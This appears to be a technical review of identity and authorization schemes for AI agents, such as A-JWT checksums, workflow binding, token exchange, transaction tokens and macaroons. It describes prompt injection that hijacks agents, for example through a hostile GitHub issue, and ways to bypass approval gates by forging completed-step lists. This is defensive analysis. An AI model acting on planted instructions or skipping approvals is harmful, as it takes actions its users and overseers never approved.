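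The check largely excludes the model itself. Most agents use a model that runs on its provider's computers, so the shim can hash the model's name but not the model. If the provider changes the model behind that name, the agent may act differently with the same checksum. A dated name, like the one in the example above, reduces this risk if the provider keeps the dated version fixed. But the draft makes the whole settings field optional, so an operator can register an agent without naming a model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, describes a protocol called SVIP that shows which model produced an output, using a verifiable signal derived from the model's internal states. Using SVIP with a hosted model would require the provider's cooperation.

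A planted instruction is harder to deal with because the attacker does not need to change anything the shim hashes. When the agent reads a hostile GitHub issue, its system prompt, tools and settings stay the same. Invariant Labs' attack through GitHub's MCP server would have left the checksum unchanged. Otsuka and colleagues use the term "puppeteering" for cases where the token is correctly signed and the hash matches, but the agent is carrying out an attacker's instructions.

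### Template rules

Many system prompts are templates with blanks that the application fills at run time. The patcher's prompt might read "Patch {package} in the following manifest: {manifest}". The completed prompt differs on every run, so its hash cannot be registered in advance. Goswami therefore hashes the template and adds a list of permitted substitutions. In the paper, this is the main defense against prompt injection.

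He gives no example of a substitution rule, but one could work for `{package}`. Requiring the value to be the name of a package on osv.dev would leave very little room for an instruction. A rule for `{manifest}` would be harder to write because the file can contain comments and descriptions in ordinary language. A rule strict enough to exclude every sentence that might influence the model would also exclude many genuine manifests. Much of what an agent reads never enters the template, because the program usually adds tool results to the conversation as separate messages. To cover those, the rules would have to apply to every message the model receives.

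Goswami acknowledges the difficulty, which he describes as a gap between the time of the check and the time of use, and writes that legitimate substitutions are "difficult to distinguish from prompt injections". He maintains that A-JWT allows the substitutions and rejects the injections, but adds that this "is yet to be tested" across a range of real situations. The Goswami draft replaces the template rules with a general entry for checking inputs and model outputs, but does not specify how to check them. On this evidence, the checksum should not count as a defense against prompt injection, except where the blanks in a template accept only a narrow set of values.

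### Hardware attestation

The scheme depends on a shim that runs on the client's machine. Goswami calls the shim tamper-proof and lists it as a trusted component, but lists the application around it as untrusted. Someone who controls the machine can modify the shim, or write a program that sends the right checksum without running the registered agent.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents involving the credentials of agents or developers, which give good reason to worry about client machines. In one, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. In a group of attacks on coding agents, settings files in a repository bypassed the agents' requests for the user's trust. The shim runs inside the process it is supposed to restrict. Ganesan identifies this as a common weakness in controls, because text that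 takes over the agent may also disable its safeguards.

For high-security systems, Goswami suggests optional attestation by a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In remote attestation, the hardware measures the program it has loaded and signs the result, and a remote server compares the measurement with the expected one. This would replace the shim's statement about itself with one signed by hardware, which the client's owner cannot easily falsify. The paper does not specify a protocol.

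Attestation would solve the problem of a modified shim, but not the other two. If the model runs on a provider's servers, a client-side TEE measures only the program that calls the model. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that a TEE confirms that the running code is the code that was loaded, but cannot distinguish an agent's own reasoning from reasoning that an attacker has redirected.

Many agents also run on machines that cannot provide this protection. Ganesan proposes four assurance levels that a service could use in its rules:

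- AL0: the keys exist only in software.
- AL1: the operating system stores the keys without separate hardware, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity.
- AL2: dedicated hardware holds the keys, but the agent's software is not isolated.
- AL3: a TEE holds the keys, isolates the agent's code and measures the program that runs it.

A developer's laptop typically reaches AL2, which protects the key from theft but provides no reliable evidence of the agent's prompt. AL3 requires suitable cloud servers.

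Ganesan's own design treats the agent as untrusted and moves the keys out of its process. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps them in secure hardware, with one key for each combination of agent and service. This addresses a weakness of A-JWT, in which malicious code running beside the agent can copy its key. The authenticator signs only for processes it launched. The program that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live network connection, so the model cannot choose which address the signature is for. A hijacked agent cannot log in to an attacker's server with a key meant for GitHub, but it can still misuse GitHub within its permissions. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, and the design does not cover attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine.

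### Workload identity

Companies can already identify running programs without trusting what those programs report. SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads, such as processes, containers or services. In SPIRE, its reference implementation, a background program on each machine checks the properties of any workload that requests a credential, such as its user account, its cloud instance and the hash of its container image. If these match the registered values, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or JWT. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production, together with OAuth and work from WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity.

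One WIMSE mechanism, the proof token, resembles A-JWT's per-agent signature. The workload signs the method, address and time of each request, so its identity can still be verified after the request passes through intermediate servers. AIMS, a draft that individuals submitted to the working group, applies these mechanisms to agents.

Workload identity has a sounder basis than A-JWT's checksum because a program outside the workload makes the measurement. It also distinguishes between running copies of the same agent, to which A-JWT would give the same identity. But the four patching agents would have the same workload identity if they ran in one container. Changing the prompt changes the image digest only if the prompt is part of the image, and many applications fetch their prompts from a database or a separate service.

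An operator can avoid the first limitation by running the classifier and the patcher in separate containers. The operating system then keeps their keys and memory apart, and the bridge identifier becomes unnecessary. This uses more resources and complicates the application, but it relies on a boundary that engineers have tested for years. Separate containers do not help with hijacked agents. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content".

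### Agent claims in OIDC-A

OpenID Connect is a layer on top of OAuth that lets a service learn who has signed in. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending it to describe agents. The identity token must include the agent's type, model, provider and a unique identifier for the running instance, and should include the model's version. A bank could then refuse agents from unknown providers, or investigate one instance after a suspicious payment.

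These claims are easier for a resource server to interpret than a hash, but less specific. If two agents had the same model and provider but opposite instructions, their claims could differ only in the instance identifier. The claims also aren't proof by themselves, because the bank has to trust that the issuer checked them.

For proof, OIDC-A recommends a further claim, `agent_attestation`, which contains or refers to evidence from a system such as a trusted execution environment (TEE). The bank checks the signature on the evidence, compares the measurements with known-good values, and uses a one-time number and a timestamp to rule out a replay. It can also use a dedicated attestation endpoint to help with these checks.

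| Method | What it identifies | Who makes the measurement | Does it detect a changed prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-JWT checksum | One configuration of an agent | The shim, inside the client | Yes, if the shim is honest |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | A running workload | A program outside the workload | Only if the prompt is in the measured image |
| OIDC-A claims | An agent instance, its model and provider | The issuer, with optional attestation | Only if the attestation covers the prompt |
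| Ganesan's authenticator | A key for one agent at one service | A separate program and secure hardware | Only at AL3, if the measurement covers the prompt |

The methods can work together. SPIRE could identify the container, and a TEE could attest a shim that hashes the prompt. But someone would still have to supply the expected values, which Nagabhushanaradhya requires to be up to date and come from trustworthy sources. If an operator edits an agent's prompt every week, someone must approve and publish a new value every week, which is the same work as re-registration under A-JWT.

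## Tying a token to a registered workflow step

The checksum in an A-JWT intent token identifies the calling agent but doesn't establish whether it should act yet. The genuine patcher, with its prompt and tools unchanged, could still apply a patch that nobody has approved. A-JWT therefore lets developers optionally register a workflow, a fixed series of steps. The authorization server then issues each token for one agent at one step. In the 2025 paper, Goswami writes that a scope "grants potential", while an intent permits "exactly one concrete task (or workflow)". He compares a scope to a pass into a building, and an intent to one job inside it, such as attending a meeting in a particular room.

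### Registering the workflow

Before any run begins, the application sends the workflow to the authorization server with an administrator's token. The sample workflow in Goswami's draft has five steps, all of them required:

| Step | Agent | Needs prior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| `step_1_analyze_manifest` | `vulnerability-analyzer` | No |
| `step_2_create_patch_plan` | `patch-planner` | No |
| `step_3_approval_gate` | None | No; this is the gate |
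| `step_4_apply_patch` | `vulnerability-patcher-v1` | Yes |
| `step_5_verify_patch` | `patch-verifier` | No |

The record for each step contains an identifier and fields for whether the step is required, whether it needs approval and whether it is itself an approval gate. An optional field specifies which agent may perform the step. The record has no field for a repository, file, scope or user.

The paper describes workflows as directed acyclic graphs, which can branch, but the draft has only an ordered list of steps. An optional step can represent a simple branch, but a process that follows one of two long paths would probably need two workflows. The sample registration also sends the steps as a JSON object, which has no inherent order, as Goswami notes in his rules for checksums. An array would preserve the order, which the server needs.

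### A token request for the patching step

Suppose the planner has written a patch plan and the repository's owner has approved it. The shim, the A-JWT library inside the application, now requests a token for the patcher:

```json
{
  "grant_type": "agent_checksum",
  "agent_id": "vulnerability-patcher-v1",
  "computed_checksum": "sha256:a3c7f2e8...",
  "workflow_enabled": true,
  "workflow_id": "auto-patch-workflow-v1",
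  "workflow_step": "step_4_apply_patch",
  "requested_scopes": ["repo:write"],
  "audience": "api.github.com"
}
```

The request also has a `delegation_context` field with two lists. `chain` names the agents that passed the work along, here the supervisor and then the planner. `completed_steps` names the finished steps, here the first three in the table above.

Goswami requires the authorization server to process the request in this order:

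1. It checks that the grant type is `agent_checksum`.
2. It looks for the patcher in its registry of agents.
3. It compares the submitted checksum with the patcher's latest registered one.
4. Because `workflow_enabled` is true, it looks up the workflow and the step and checks that the patcher may perform that step. It then checks that `completed_steps` contains every required earlier step. Step 4 needs approval, so the server also finds the nearest earlier approval gate, step 3, and checks that the list includes it.
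5. It creates and signs the intent token.

If the patcher had skipped the approval gate and the shim had listed only steps 1 and 2, the server would have stopped at the fourth check and returned the error `workflow_step_unauthorized`. The classifier would get the same error if it requested a token for step 4, because the workflow assigns that step to the patcher.

None of these checks compares the requested scopes with the step. Goswami lists binding scopes to workflow steps as one of his defenses, and he allows the server to grant fewer scopes than the client requests. But the step records don't include scopes, so the server has no registered value to compare with the request. An agent at step 1, which only needs to read a manifest, could ask for `repo:write`. Whether it got that scope would depend on rules that each operator adds.

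The request above follows the draft's example of a complete run, but parts of that example break the draft's own rules. The supervisor requests a token for step 1, though the workflow assigns that step to `vulnerability-analyzer`. The patcher's chain ends with the planner, although Goswami recommends checking that the requesting agent comes last. Another sample request names a step, `step_3_patch_application`, that is not in the registered workflow. Goswami could easily correct these mistakes, but until he does, developers who follow different examples may build incompatible clients and servers.

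### The claims in the intent token

The token for the patcher contains the usual issuer, audience, expiry time and scope, the agent's public key, and two groups of new claims:

```json
{
  "agent_proof": {
    "registration_id": "reg_vulnerability-patcher-v1_1735680000",
    "agent_checksum": "sha256:a3c7f2e8..."
  },
  "intent": {
    "executed_by": "vulnerability-patcher-v1",
    "workflow_id": "auto-patch-workflow-v1",
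    "workflow_step": "step_4_apply_patch",
    "step_sequence_hash": "a7c9e2f4b8d61c3f",
    "delegation_chain": "f3e8d9c7b2a41a3c"
  }
}
```

The two 16-character hashes are placeholders from the draft. The paper and the draft differ on several claims:

| Claim | In the 2025 paper | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| `workflow_id` | The registered workflow | Same |
| `workflow_step` | The current step | Same |
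| `executed_by` | The agent performing the step | Same; repeats the token's subject, `sub` |
| `initiated_by` | The agent that started the work | Absent |
| `delegation_chain` | A readable list of agents | A hash of the list |
| `step_sequence_hash` | A hash of the sequence of steps | A hash of the completed steps and the current one |
| `execution_context` | Repository, branch and commit | Absent |
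| `agent_proof` | Checksum, registration number and version | Checksum and registration number |

Neither version has a claim for the user. In the photo-printing example, `sub` identified the owner of the photos. In Goswami's draft it identifies the agent, and in the paper's sample token it identifies the application. The paper's `initiated_by` doesn't identify the user either, since its sample value is `orchestrator`. GitHub can therefore identify the agent but not the user it is acting for.

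The draft's definitions also mention the user's approval status and a `workflow_hash`, but its list of claims includes neither. The hash could have tied the token to one version of the workflow. Without it, an administrator could remove the approval gate from the registered workflow and keep the same `workflow_id`, and GitHub could not detect the change from that identifier.

The loss of `execution_context` matters more in practice. In the paper's example, `execution_context` contains the repository `example/project`, the branch `main` and a commit. If GitHub compared these with each call, it could refuse an edit to any other repository. In the draft, the patcher's tokens for two different repositories would have the same workflow claims. Goswami doesn't explain in the paper how the authorization server would verify the context. The server might copy whatever the shim sent.

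Goswami acknowledges that the readable claims can reveal a company's internal processes to every service its agents call. He suggests encrypting the workflow fields or replacing step names with arbitrary labels.

### Computing the sequence hash

To compute `step_sequence_hash`, the authorization server joins the completed steps and the current step with vertical bars, hashes the result with SHA-256 and keeps the first 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits:

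hash = first16(SHA-256(*s₁* | *s₂* | … | *sₙ*))

Here *sₙ* is the current step, and the bars are part of the hashed text. For the patcher, that text is:

```
step_1_analyze_manifest|step_2_create_patch_plan|step_3_approval_gate|step_4_apply_patch
```

The server computes `delegation_chain` in the same way from `supervisor-agent|patch-planner|vulnerability-patcher-v1`.

GitHub cannot recover the steps from the hash. It would need a list of acceptable sequences to hash and compare with it. At step 4 of the sample workflow, only one sequence is acceptable, but each optional earlier step would double the number, so three optional steps would produce eight.

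Goswami writes that the hashes let resource servers detect skipped steps and altered chains, but this works only if the client reports its steps truthfully. A client that falsely lists the expected steps gets the expected hash. The hash also adds no protection against tampering, because the authorization server's signature already covers the whole token. The hash does reflect the order of the steps. The fourth check tests only whether the required steps are in the list, so a client could list the approval before the plan and still pass, but its token would contain a different hash.

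### GitHub's checks

When the patcher calls GitHub with the token, the resource server in Goswami's design verifies the authorization server's signature, the expiry time, the issuer and the audience. It then checks that the token contains the agent's checksum and registration number. If the workflow claims apply, it checks that the workflow is the expected one and that the current step may use this API. Finally, it checks the scope and, if the server requires one, a signature made with the agent's key.

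To perform the workflow check, GitHub needs to know what each customer's step names mean. In the draft's procedure, GitHub fetches only public keys from the authorization server, so someone would have to configure separately that `step_4_apply_patch` may open a pull request and `step_1_analyze_manifest` may only read files. A large service with many customers has little reason to maintain such rules.

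Services that don't support A-JWT can ignore the new claims and treat the token as an ordinary JWT. This makes A-JWT easier to adopt, but when a service ignores the claims, only the authorization server checks the workflow. In his experiment, Goswami placed a proxy in front of GitHub and osv.dev to act as the resource server. A company could do the same without waiting for GitHub to support A-JWT, as long as its agents could reach the service only through the proxy.

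### Checks that depend on the client

The client decides whether the workflow check takes place, because `workflow_enabled` is an optional request parameter that defaults to false. A client that omits it skips the fourth check and can receive a token without `workflow_id` or `workflow_step`. GitHub could reject such a token, but the draft makes GitHub's workflow check conditional too. Storing the setting in the agent's registration would be safer, because the patcher could then never get `repo:write` without naming a step.

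The client also supplies the list of completed steps that the server checks. In Goswami's table of defenses, the authorization server tracks each workflow's progress, but his validation procedure uses only the list in the request. An attacker who controls the application can add `step_3_approval_gate` to that list. An attacker who doesn't know the step's name may get it from the server, because the sample error response lists the missing steps.

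The server could keep a partial record, since it issues a token for each step whose agent requests one. But a token for step 2 would not show that the planner had finished, and step 3 has no agent to request a token. The draft also describes the approval in two ways. In its diagram, the authorization server asks the user for approval when the patcher requests its token. In the text, the user has already approved, and the server only checks that the client's list includes step 3. The diagram's version is much safer because the server gets the approval directly from the user, but Goswami does not define the messages this would need.

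Even an accurate list doesn't establish what the user approved. The request contains no identifier for the run, so the server cannot distinguish this morning's approval from last week's. It also contains no copy or hash of the patch plan, so if the owner approves an update to one package and the planner then rewrites the plan, the patcher can still get a token for step 4 with the same list.

These weaknesses matter less when an attacker has hijacked only the model. In Goswami's paper, the shim records tool calls as they happen, so the model does not write the list of completed steps. Planted text might lead the patcher to treat a fix as too urgent to wait for approval, but an uncompromised shim would still report only steps 1 and 2, and the server would refuse the token. This protection requires the shim to mark the approval gate as complete only after a person has agreed, and the draft doesn't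 define what counts as completing a step.

### The delegation assertion

A-JWT's delegation assertion is meant to prove that an agent may carry out a workflow for a user. It consists of token claims about who handed work to whom, which the authorization server builds from the client's list of agent names. The supervisor signs nothing when it gives work to the planner, so the server's signature establishes only that the server accepted the list, not that the handover took place.

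Goswami is inconsistent about how far the server must check the chain. In one passage, the server "SHOULD" confirm that all the agents are registered and that each parent agent authorized the delegation. In IETF documents, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason. In a later passage, the server "MUST" check that the chain is consistent with the workflow. Goswami does not explain how to perform either check. The registered workflow assigns agents to steps but does not record which agent may delegate to which.

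He also recommends that the authorization server keep its own record of delegations and revoke every token in a chain when a parent agent is compromised, which would be an improvement. He suggests that resource servers check whether any agent in the chain has lost its registration, but in the draft they receive only the hash. GitHub could not identify the supervisor from the hash unless it already had a list of possible chains.

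Each intent token must contain the agent's public key, but the server's response must label the token `Bearer`. DPoP instead uses the label `DPoP` to signal that every call needs a signed proof. An ordinary OAuth library given the label `Bearer` would send the token without a proof. A strict resource server would reject the call, and a lenient one would accept the token as a bearer token, which a thief could also use.

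Goswami published version -00 of the draft on 31 December 2025 and version -01 on 27 June 2026. The revision does not fix the problems with the default setting, the client's list of completed steps, the conflicting rules for the chain or the `Bearer` label, which are the same in both versions.

### The developer's plan and the user's request

The registered workflow is the developer's plan, the same for every user and every run. Only the application and the authorization server take part in registration, and an administrator's token authorizes it. But in the paper, Goswami calls approved workflows "a representation of user intent", and the draft likewise defines workflow binding in terms of a user-approved workflow.

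Suppose one repository owner wants every vulnerable package replaced, while another wants only critical fixes because a routine update broke her program. Both runs go through the same five steps, and the patcher's workflow claims are identical. If the patcher updates every package in the second repository, it violates the owner's request but still follows the registered workflow.

The token doesn't limit the arguments of a call either. During step 4, the patcher has `repo:write` for about five minutes. It could edit a deployment script or open fifty pull requests, and all the workflow claims would still be correct. In Sharma and colleagues' terms, the workflow step limits when an agent may use an operator but doesn't limit the operands. Another check, such as a GitHub rule or a human review before the patcher merges the pull request, has to cover the file and the version.

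### Agents that plan at run time

Goswami's draft opens with agents that "dynamically generate workflows" and create sub-agents, but the server can check only workflows and sub-agents that have already been registered. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why last night's build failed and fix it. The cause could be an expired certificate, a full disk or a vulnerable package. The agent chooses its next step after reading the logs, so the developer has no complete list of steps to register.

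Goswami acknowledges that registering each new workflow makes the system harder to scale and govern. He allows operators to turn off workflow tracking, but this leaves some of the threats he identifies unaddressed. He also proposes a tool that would infer workflows from the application's source code before deployment. The prototype does not include the tool, which could find only the steps that a programmer had written into the code.

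A developer could register a coarse workflow instead, such as "investigate, get approval, make the change". This would still require approval, but place almost no limit on the change itself. The application could also register each plan as the model produces it. The application would then need an administrator's token while running, and a hijacked planner could register an attacker's plan unless a person or a separate program reviewed each plan first.

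Workflow binding is better suited to repetitive processes like patching, because their steps and approvals rarely change. Developers can also enforce the order of these steps in ordinary code. A-JWT could improve on this by having the authorization server enforce the order from outside the application, but this adds little protection while the server relies on the application to report which steps are complete.

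### Threat model and prototype

Goswami identified his twelve threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft method that divides security threats into six categories:

| STRIDE category | Threats on Goswami's list |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating an agent; replaying a stolen token; replacing the shim |
| Tampering | Modifying an agent while it runs; prompt injection; changing a registered workflow |
| Repudiation | Leaving no proof of which user intent led to an action; forging a delegation chain |
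| Information disclosure | Reading agents' prompts and configurations |
| Denial of service | None |
| Elevation of privilege | Manipulating an agent with more access; skipping workflow steps; using broader scopes than a step needs |

He pairs each threat with a precedent, such as the Heartbleed vulnerability of 2014 for stolen tokens and the SolarWinds attack of 2020 for a replaced library. Most of these involve conventional software, so they are good evidence that such attacks happen, but not that agents commonly face them.

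The protocol lacks at least one defense that Goswami attributes to it. The draft relies on an "intent hash" to prove which user's intent led to an action, but the token has no claim for that hash or for the user. An investigator could trace a bad edit to the patcher and to step 4, but would need the application's logs to find out who asked for it.

In the second phase of his experiment, Goswami repeated the threat scenarios on the patching system, replacing the client-credentials tokens with intent tokens. He reports that a Python prototype of A-JWT stopped the threats by refusing to issue a token, refusing access at the resource server or other means. In the paper's introduction, he describes the result as "blocking 100 % of threat requests".

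The paper omits the number of attempts, the name of the language model and the number of legitimate requests that succeeded. The last omission matters because a system that refused every request would also block every threat. Goswami chose the threats, designed the defenses and ran the test himself. His threat list includes manipulation of workflow tracking, but he doesn't describe a scenario in which the client submits a false list of completed steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether the design would stop an attacker who has read the draft.

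The baseline was also easy to beat, because one token represented all four agents. Four separately registered OAuth clients with DPoP would have been a stronger baseline. A comparison with that setup could show what the workflow claims add, but Goswami does not report one.

Goswami's overhead figures are hard to compare. The paper's abstract gives less than one millisecond. Its list of contributions gives less than two milliseconds for the checks that detect one agent impersonating another, including optional hardware attestation. The draft reports that issuing a token takes about 4.3 percent longer than in standard OAuth. These figures may all be correct for different operations, but Goswami does not explain how he measured them. He does acknowledge that short-lived tokens mean more frequent requests to the authorization server, which adds overhead that a figure for a single request would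 not include.

Goswami promised a journal article with the full results, but the June 2026 draft does not cite one and still refers to the 2025 paper for the experimental evaluation.

Goswami has also applied for a US patent on the system (application 19/315,486, dated 30 August 2025). An IETF disclosure links the application to version -00 of the draft. The patent application's title includes both "Checksum Based Identity Verification" and "Workflow Aware Token Binding", so a company wanting to use either part of A-JWT would need to check whether it needs a license.

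## Recording delegation from agent to agent

A-JWT's delegation assertion lists the agents that passed work along, but not the user. Other designs list the user first, then add each agent as the work reaches it, so GitHub could see which user the patcher is acting for. Some also limit how much authority each agent can pass to the next.

### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest way to let an agent act for a user is to give it the user's own token, so that the service treats the agent's calls as the user's. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as separate identities. The others run them on shared API keys (45.6 percent) or on credentials inherited from people.

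*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates a user has the user's rights within some context, and services in that context cannot tell the agent from the user. The agent's token may still have a narrow scope, a short lifetime or a single permitted use. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the agent and the user.

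If the patcher deletes a file with an impersonation token, GitHub's log shows the repository's owner deleting it. With a delegation token, the log shows the patcher acting for the owner, and an administrator can block the patcher without locking the owner out. An ordinary OAuth token can identify the user in `sub` and the application in `client_id`, but the four patching agents share one application, so these fields don't identify which agent acted.

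### A three-hop token exchange

In a token exchange, a client sends the authorization server one token and receives another. The request must contain a subject token, which represents the user. It may also specify the target service and the desired scopes, and include an actor token, which represents the party that will act for the user. Without an actor token, the exchange can only result in impersonation.

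Suppose the owner has approved the patching application, and the work then passes through three agents. Each agent exchanges the token it receives for one that names it as the actor:

| Exchange | Subject token | Actor token | Scopes requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's token | The supervisor's | `repo:write vulnerability:read` |
| 2 | The token from exchange 1 | The planner's | `repo:write vulnerability:read` |
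| 3 | The token from exchange 2 | The patcher's | `repo:write` |

The patcher's token might then contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.example",
  "aud": "api.github.com",
  "exp": 1791360300,
  "sub": "repo-owner-17",
  "scope": "repo:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "vulnerability-patcher-v1",
    "act": {
      "sub": "patch-planner",
      "act": {
        "sub": "supervisor-agent"
      }
    }
  }
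}
```

The top-level `sub` claim still identifies the owner. The outermost `act` claim names the current actor, the patcher. Each nested `act` claim names the previous agent in the chain, so the innermost one names the supervisor.

When GitHub decides whether to accept a call, RFC 8693 allows it to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed in the nested claims, are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". If a company discovers that someone has tampered with the planner, GitHub can use the nested claims to find the affected calls afterwards, but a rule that refuses every token with the planner in its chain would break the standard.

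Revoking the planner's token might not help either. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so the patcher's token stays valid unless the system also passes on revocations.

The restriction on earlier actors makes sense because the RFC requires few checks on the chain. The authorization server must validate the subject token and any actor token, but the RFC leaves the criteria to each deployment and does not require the server to confirm that both tokens came from the same session or task. The optional `may_act` claim names a party that may act for the subject, so the planner's token could identify the patcher as a permitted next actor.

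The Internet-Draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating the whole chain of actors. It defines six profiles, including three "declared" ones that disclose all of the chain, a subset of it or only the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token.

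RFC 8693 also does not require authority to shrink with each exchange. It suggests scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but a client may request any scopes and the server decides which to grant. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) objects that a client could therefore receive a token with more authority than an intermediate agent held. This is a fair criticism of the standard's minimum requirements, though an authorization server can prevent such an increase by checking the requested scopes against those of the subject token. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes narrowing an agent's authority through token exchange without adding new token claims.

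### The on-behalf-of draft

Token exchange starts from a token that the client already has and does not cover how the user agrees to a particular agent. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, add that step to the authorization-code grant:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server with an extra parameter, `requested_actor`, which identifies the agent.
2. The server may show a consent screen, which should name the application, the agent and the scopes. If the user agrees, the server issues a code tied to that user, application and agent.
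3. The client redeems the code and includes an `actor_token`, the agent's own credential. The server checks that it belongs to the agent the user approved.
4. The server issues an access token with the user in `sub`, the application in `azp` and the agent in `act`.

The resource server validates the token as usual and, if the resource requires a particular agent, also checks the `act` claim. If the token lacks a required scope, the server can return an error naming it, and the client then sends the user back for further consent. Authority can therefore grow during a task only if the user agrees.

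The draft's main benefit is that the user learns which agent will act, but its wording makes the consent screen optional. It is also inconsistent about who receives the access token, naming the client in one passage and the agent in another. The sample response labels it a bearer token valid for an hour, so `act` identifies the agent the user approved but doesn't prove that this agent sent the call.

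Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft covers only one agent. It has no procedure for the planner to hand work to the patcher, so it has no rule for narrowing the permissions passed on. The latest version expired on 26 February 2026.

### Transaction tokens

A call to a large online service often passes through many internal programs. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group, proposes a short-lived token that accompanies one request through those programs. The token is valid within a single trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, such as one company's network.

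In their example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares. The company's gateway receives the customer's access token and sends it to a transaction token service, along with the desired scope and the details of the order. The service returns a signed token:

```json
{
  "aud": "trust-domain.example",
  "txn": "97053963-771d-49cc-a4e3-20aad399c312",
  "sub": "d084sdrt234fsaw34tr23t",
  "req_wl": "apigateway.trust-domain.example",
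  "scope": "trade.stocks",
  "tctx": {
    "action": "BUY",
    "ticker": "MSFT",
    "quantity": "100"
  }
}
```

The full example also has an issue time and an expiry time six minutes later. `txn` identifies the transaction, `req_wl` identifies the program that asked for the token, and `tctx` holds the details that must stay the same. Every program must pass the token on unmodified. If an attacker takes over one program and changes the order to 10,000 shares, the next program can compare that number with the signed quantity and refuse the order.

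This protects operands, which an ordinary scope does not. But the draft lets each program decide how to use the details, so one that checks only the signature and expiry would accept the changed order. The tokens also do not resist replay. A program can reject a `txn` value it has seen before, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when many copies of the program run without shared memory.

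The rule on authority is stricter than the one in token exchange. The requested scope must not exceed that of the original token, and the service must refuse the request if it cannot determine the original scope. The service may later issue a replacement token with added details or fewer permitted actions, but must not expand the permitted actions or change the user or the transaction identifier. The limit on lifetime is weaker, since a replacement may outlast the token it replaces.

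Using an agent makes it harder to specify all the details of a request at the start. The stock order is complete when it reaches the gateway, but a request to patch vulnerable packages does not yet specify a file or a version. A replacement token could add these once the planner has chosen them. Later programs could then detect whether the planner's choice had been changed, but not whether it was a bad choice to begin with.

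*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, extends the design without creating a new token type or grant. In the May 2026 version, the agent requests a replacement token through the same mechanism whenever work moves to another agent. The service updates a claim called `agentic_ctx`, which carries information about the chain, and leaves `sub` and `act` as they were at the start. In RFC 8693, by contrast, the outermost `act` always names the current actor, so a program that read these tokens by the RFC's rule could mistake the first agent for the one now calling. The base design's replacement rules still apply, so the permitted actions cannot grow here either.

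GitHub is outside the company's trust domain and must not accept any of these tokens. The patcher would need a separate access token to call GitHub. For carrying the user's identity across that boundary, Tulshibagwale and colleagues refer to another IETF draft.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In all these designs, an agent must ask a server for a new token before it can pass on only part of its authority. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, lists this requirement among OAuth's structural limitations. It overlooks nested `act` claims when it states that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting a server.

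A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

Suppose the planner holds a macaroon for 40 repositories that already contains the caveat `scope = repo:write`. At 08:00 it wants the patcher to work on one of them for five minutes, so it adds two more caveats:

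```
repository = example/project
time < 2026-10-07T08:05:00Z
```

The issuer made the first signature with its secret key *K*, and each caveat produces a new signature from the one before:

*s₀* = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
*s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, "scope = repo:write")
*s₂* = HMAC(*s₁*, "repository = example/project")
*s₃* = HMAC(*s₂*, "time < 2026-10-07T08:05:00Z")

The planner already has *s₁*, so it can compute *s₂* and *s₃* without contacting anyone. It gives the patcher the identifier, the three caveats and *s₃*. The patcher can add its own caveat by using *s₃* as the next key, but removing the time limit would require *s₂*, which it cannot derive from *s₃*.

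When the patcher makes a call, the service starts from *K*, recomputes the signatures and checks that the last one matches. It then checks the call against every caveat, so it rejects an edit to another repository or an edit at 08:06.

The service needs *K* to verify a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can also create one. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons for simple cases within one trust domain where all the verifying services are trusted. Biscuit, a newer format, replaces HMAC with public-key signatures. Each narrowing adds a signed block to the token. A service can verify the blocks with the issuer's public key but cannot use that key to create tokens. Biscuit expresses its conditions in a logic language based on Datalog.

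According to *AIP*, the Delegation Capability Tokens that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed for agents in 2026 build directly on macaroons. *AgentCap* (2026) uses a related structure in which each agent signs the token it gives to the next. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking at each hop that the signature is valid, that the constraints stay within the parent's, and that nobody has revoked the token. Separate rules specify which types of agent may delegate to which and how deep a chain may go. The signatures also record who narrowed the token, whereas a plain macaroon does not show who added a caveat.

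A verifier can reject a token that widens authority only if it can determine which of two permissions is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that this requires an ordering of scopes, which differs between services. A five-minute limit is clearly narrower than a one-hour limit, but only GitHub can define whether permission to merge a pull request includes permission to edit a file.

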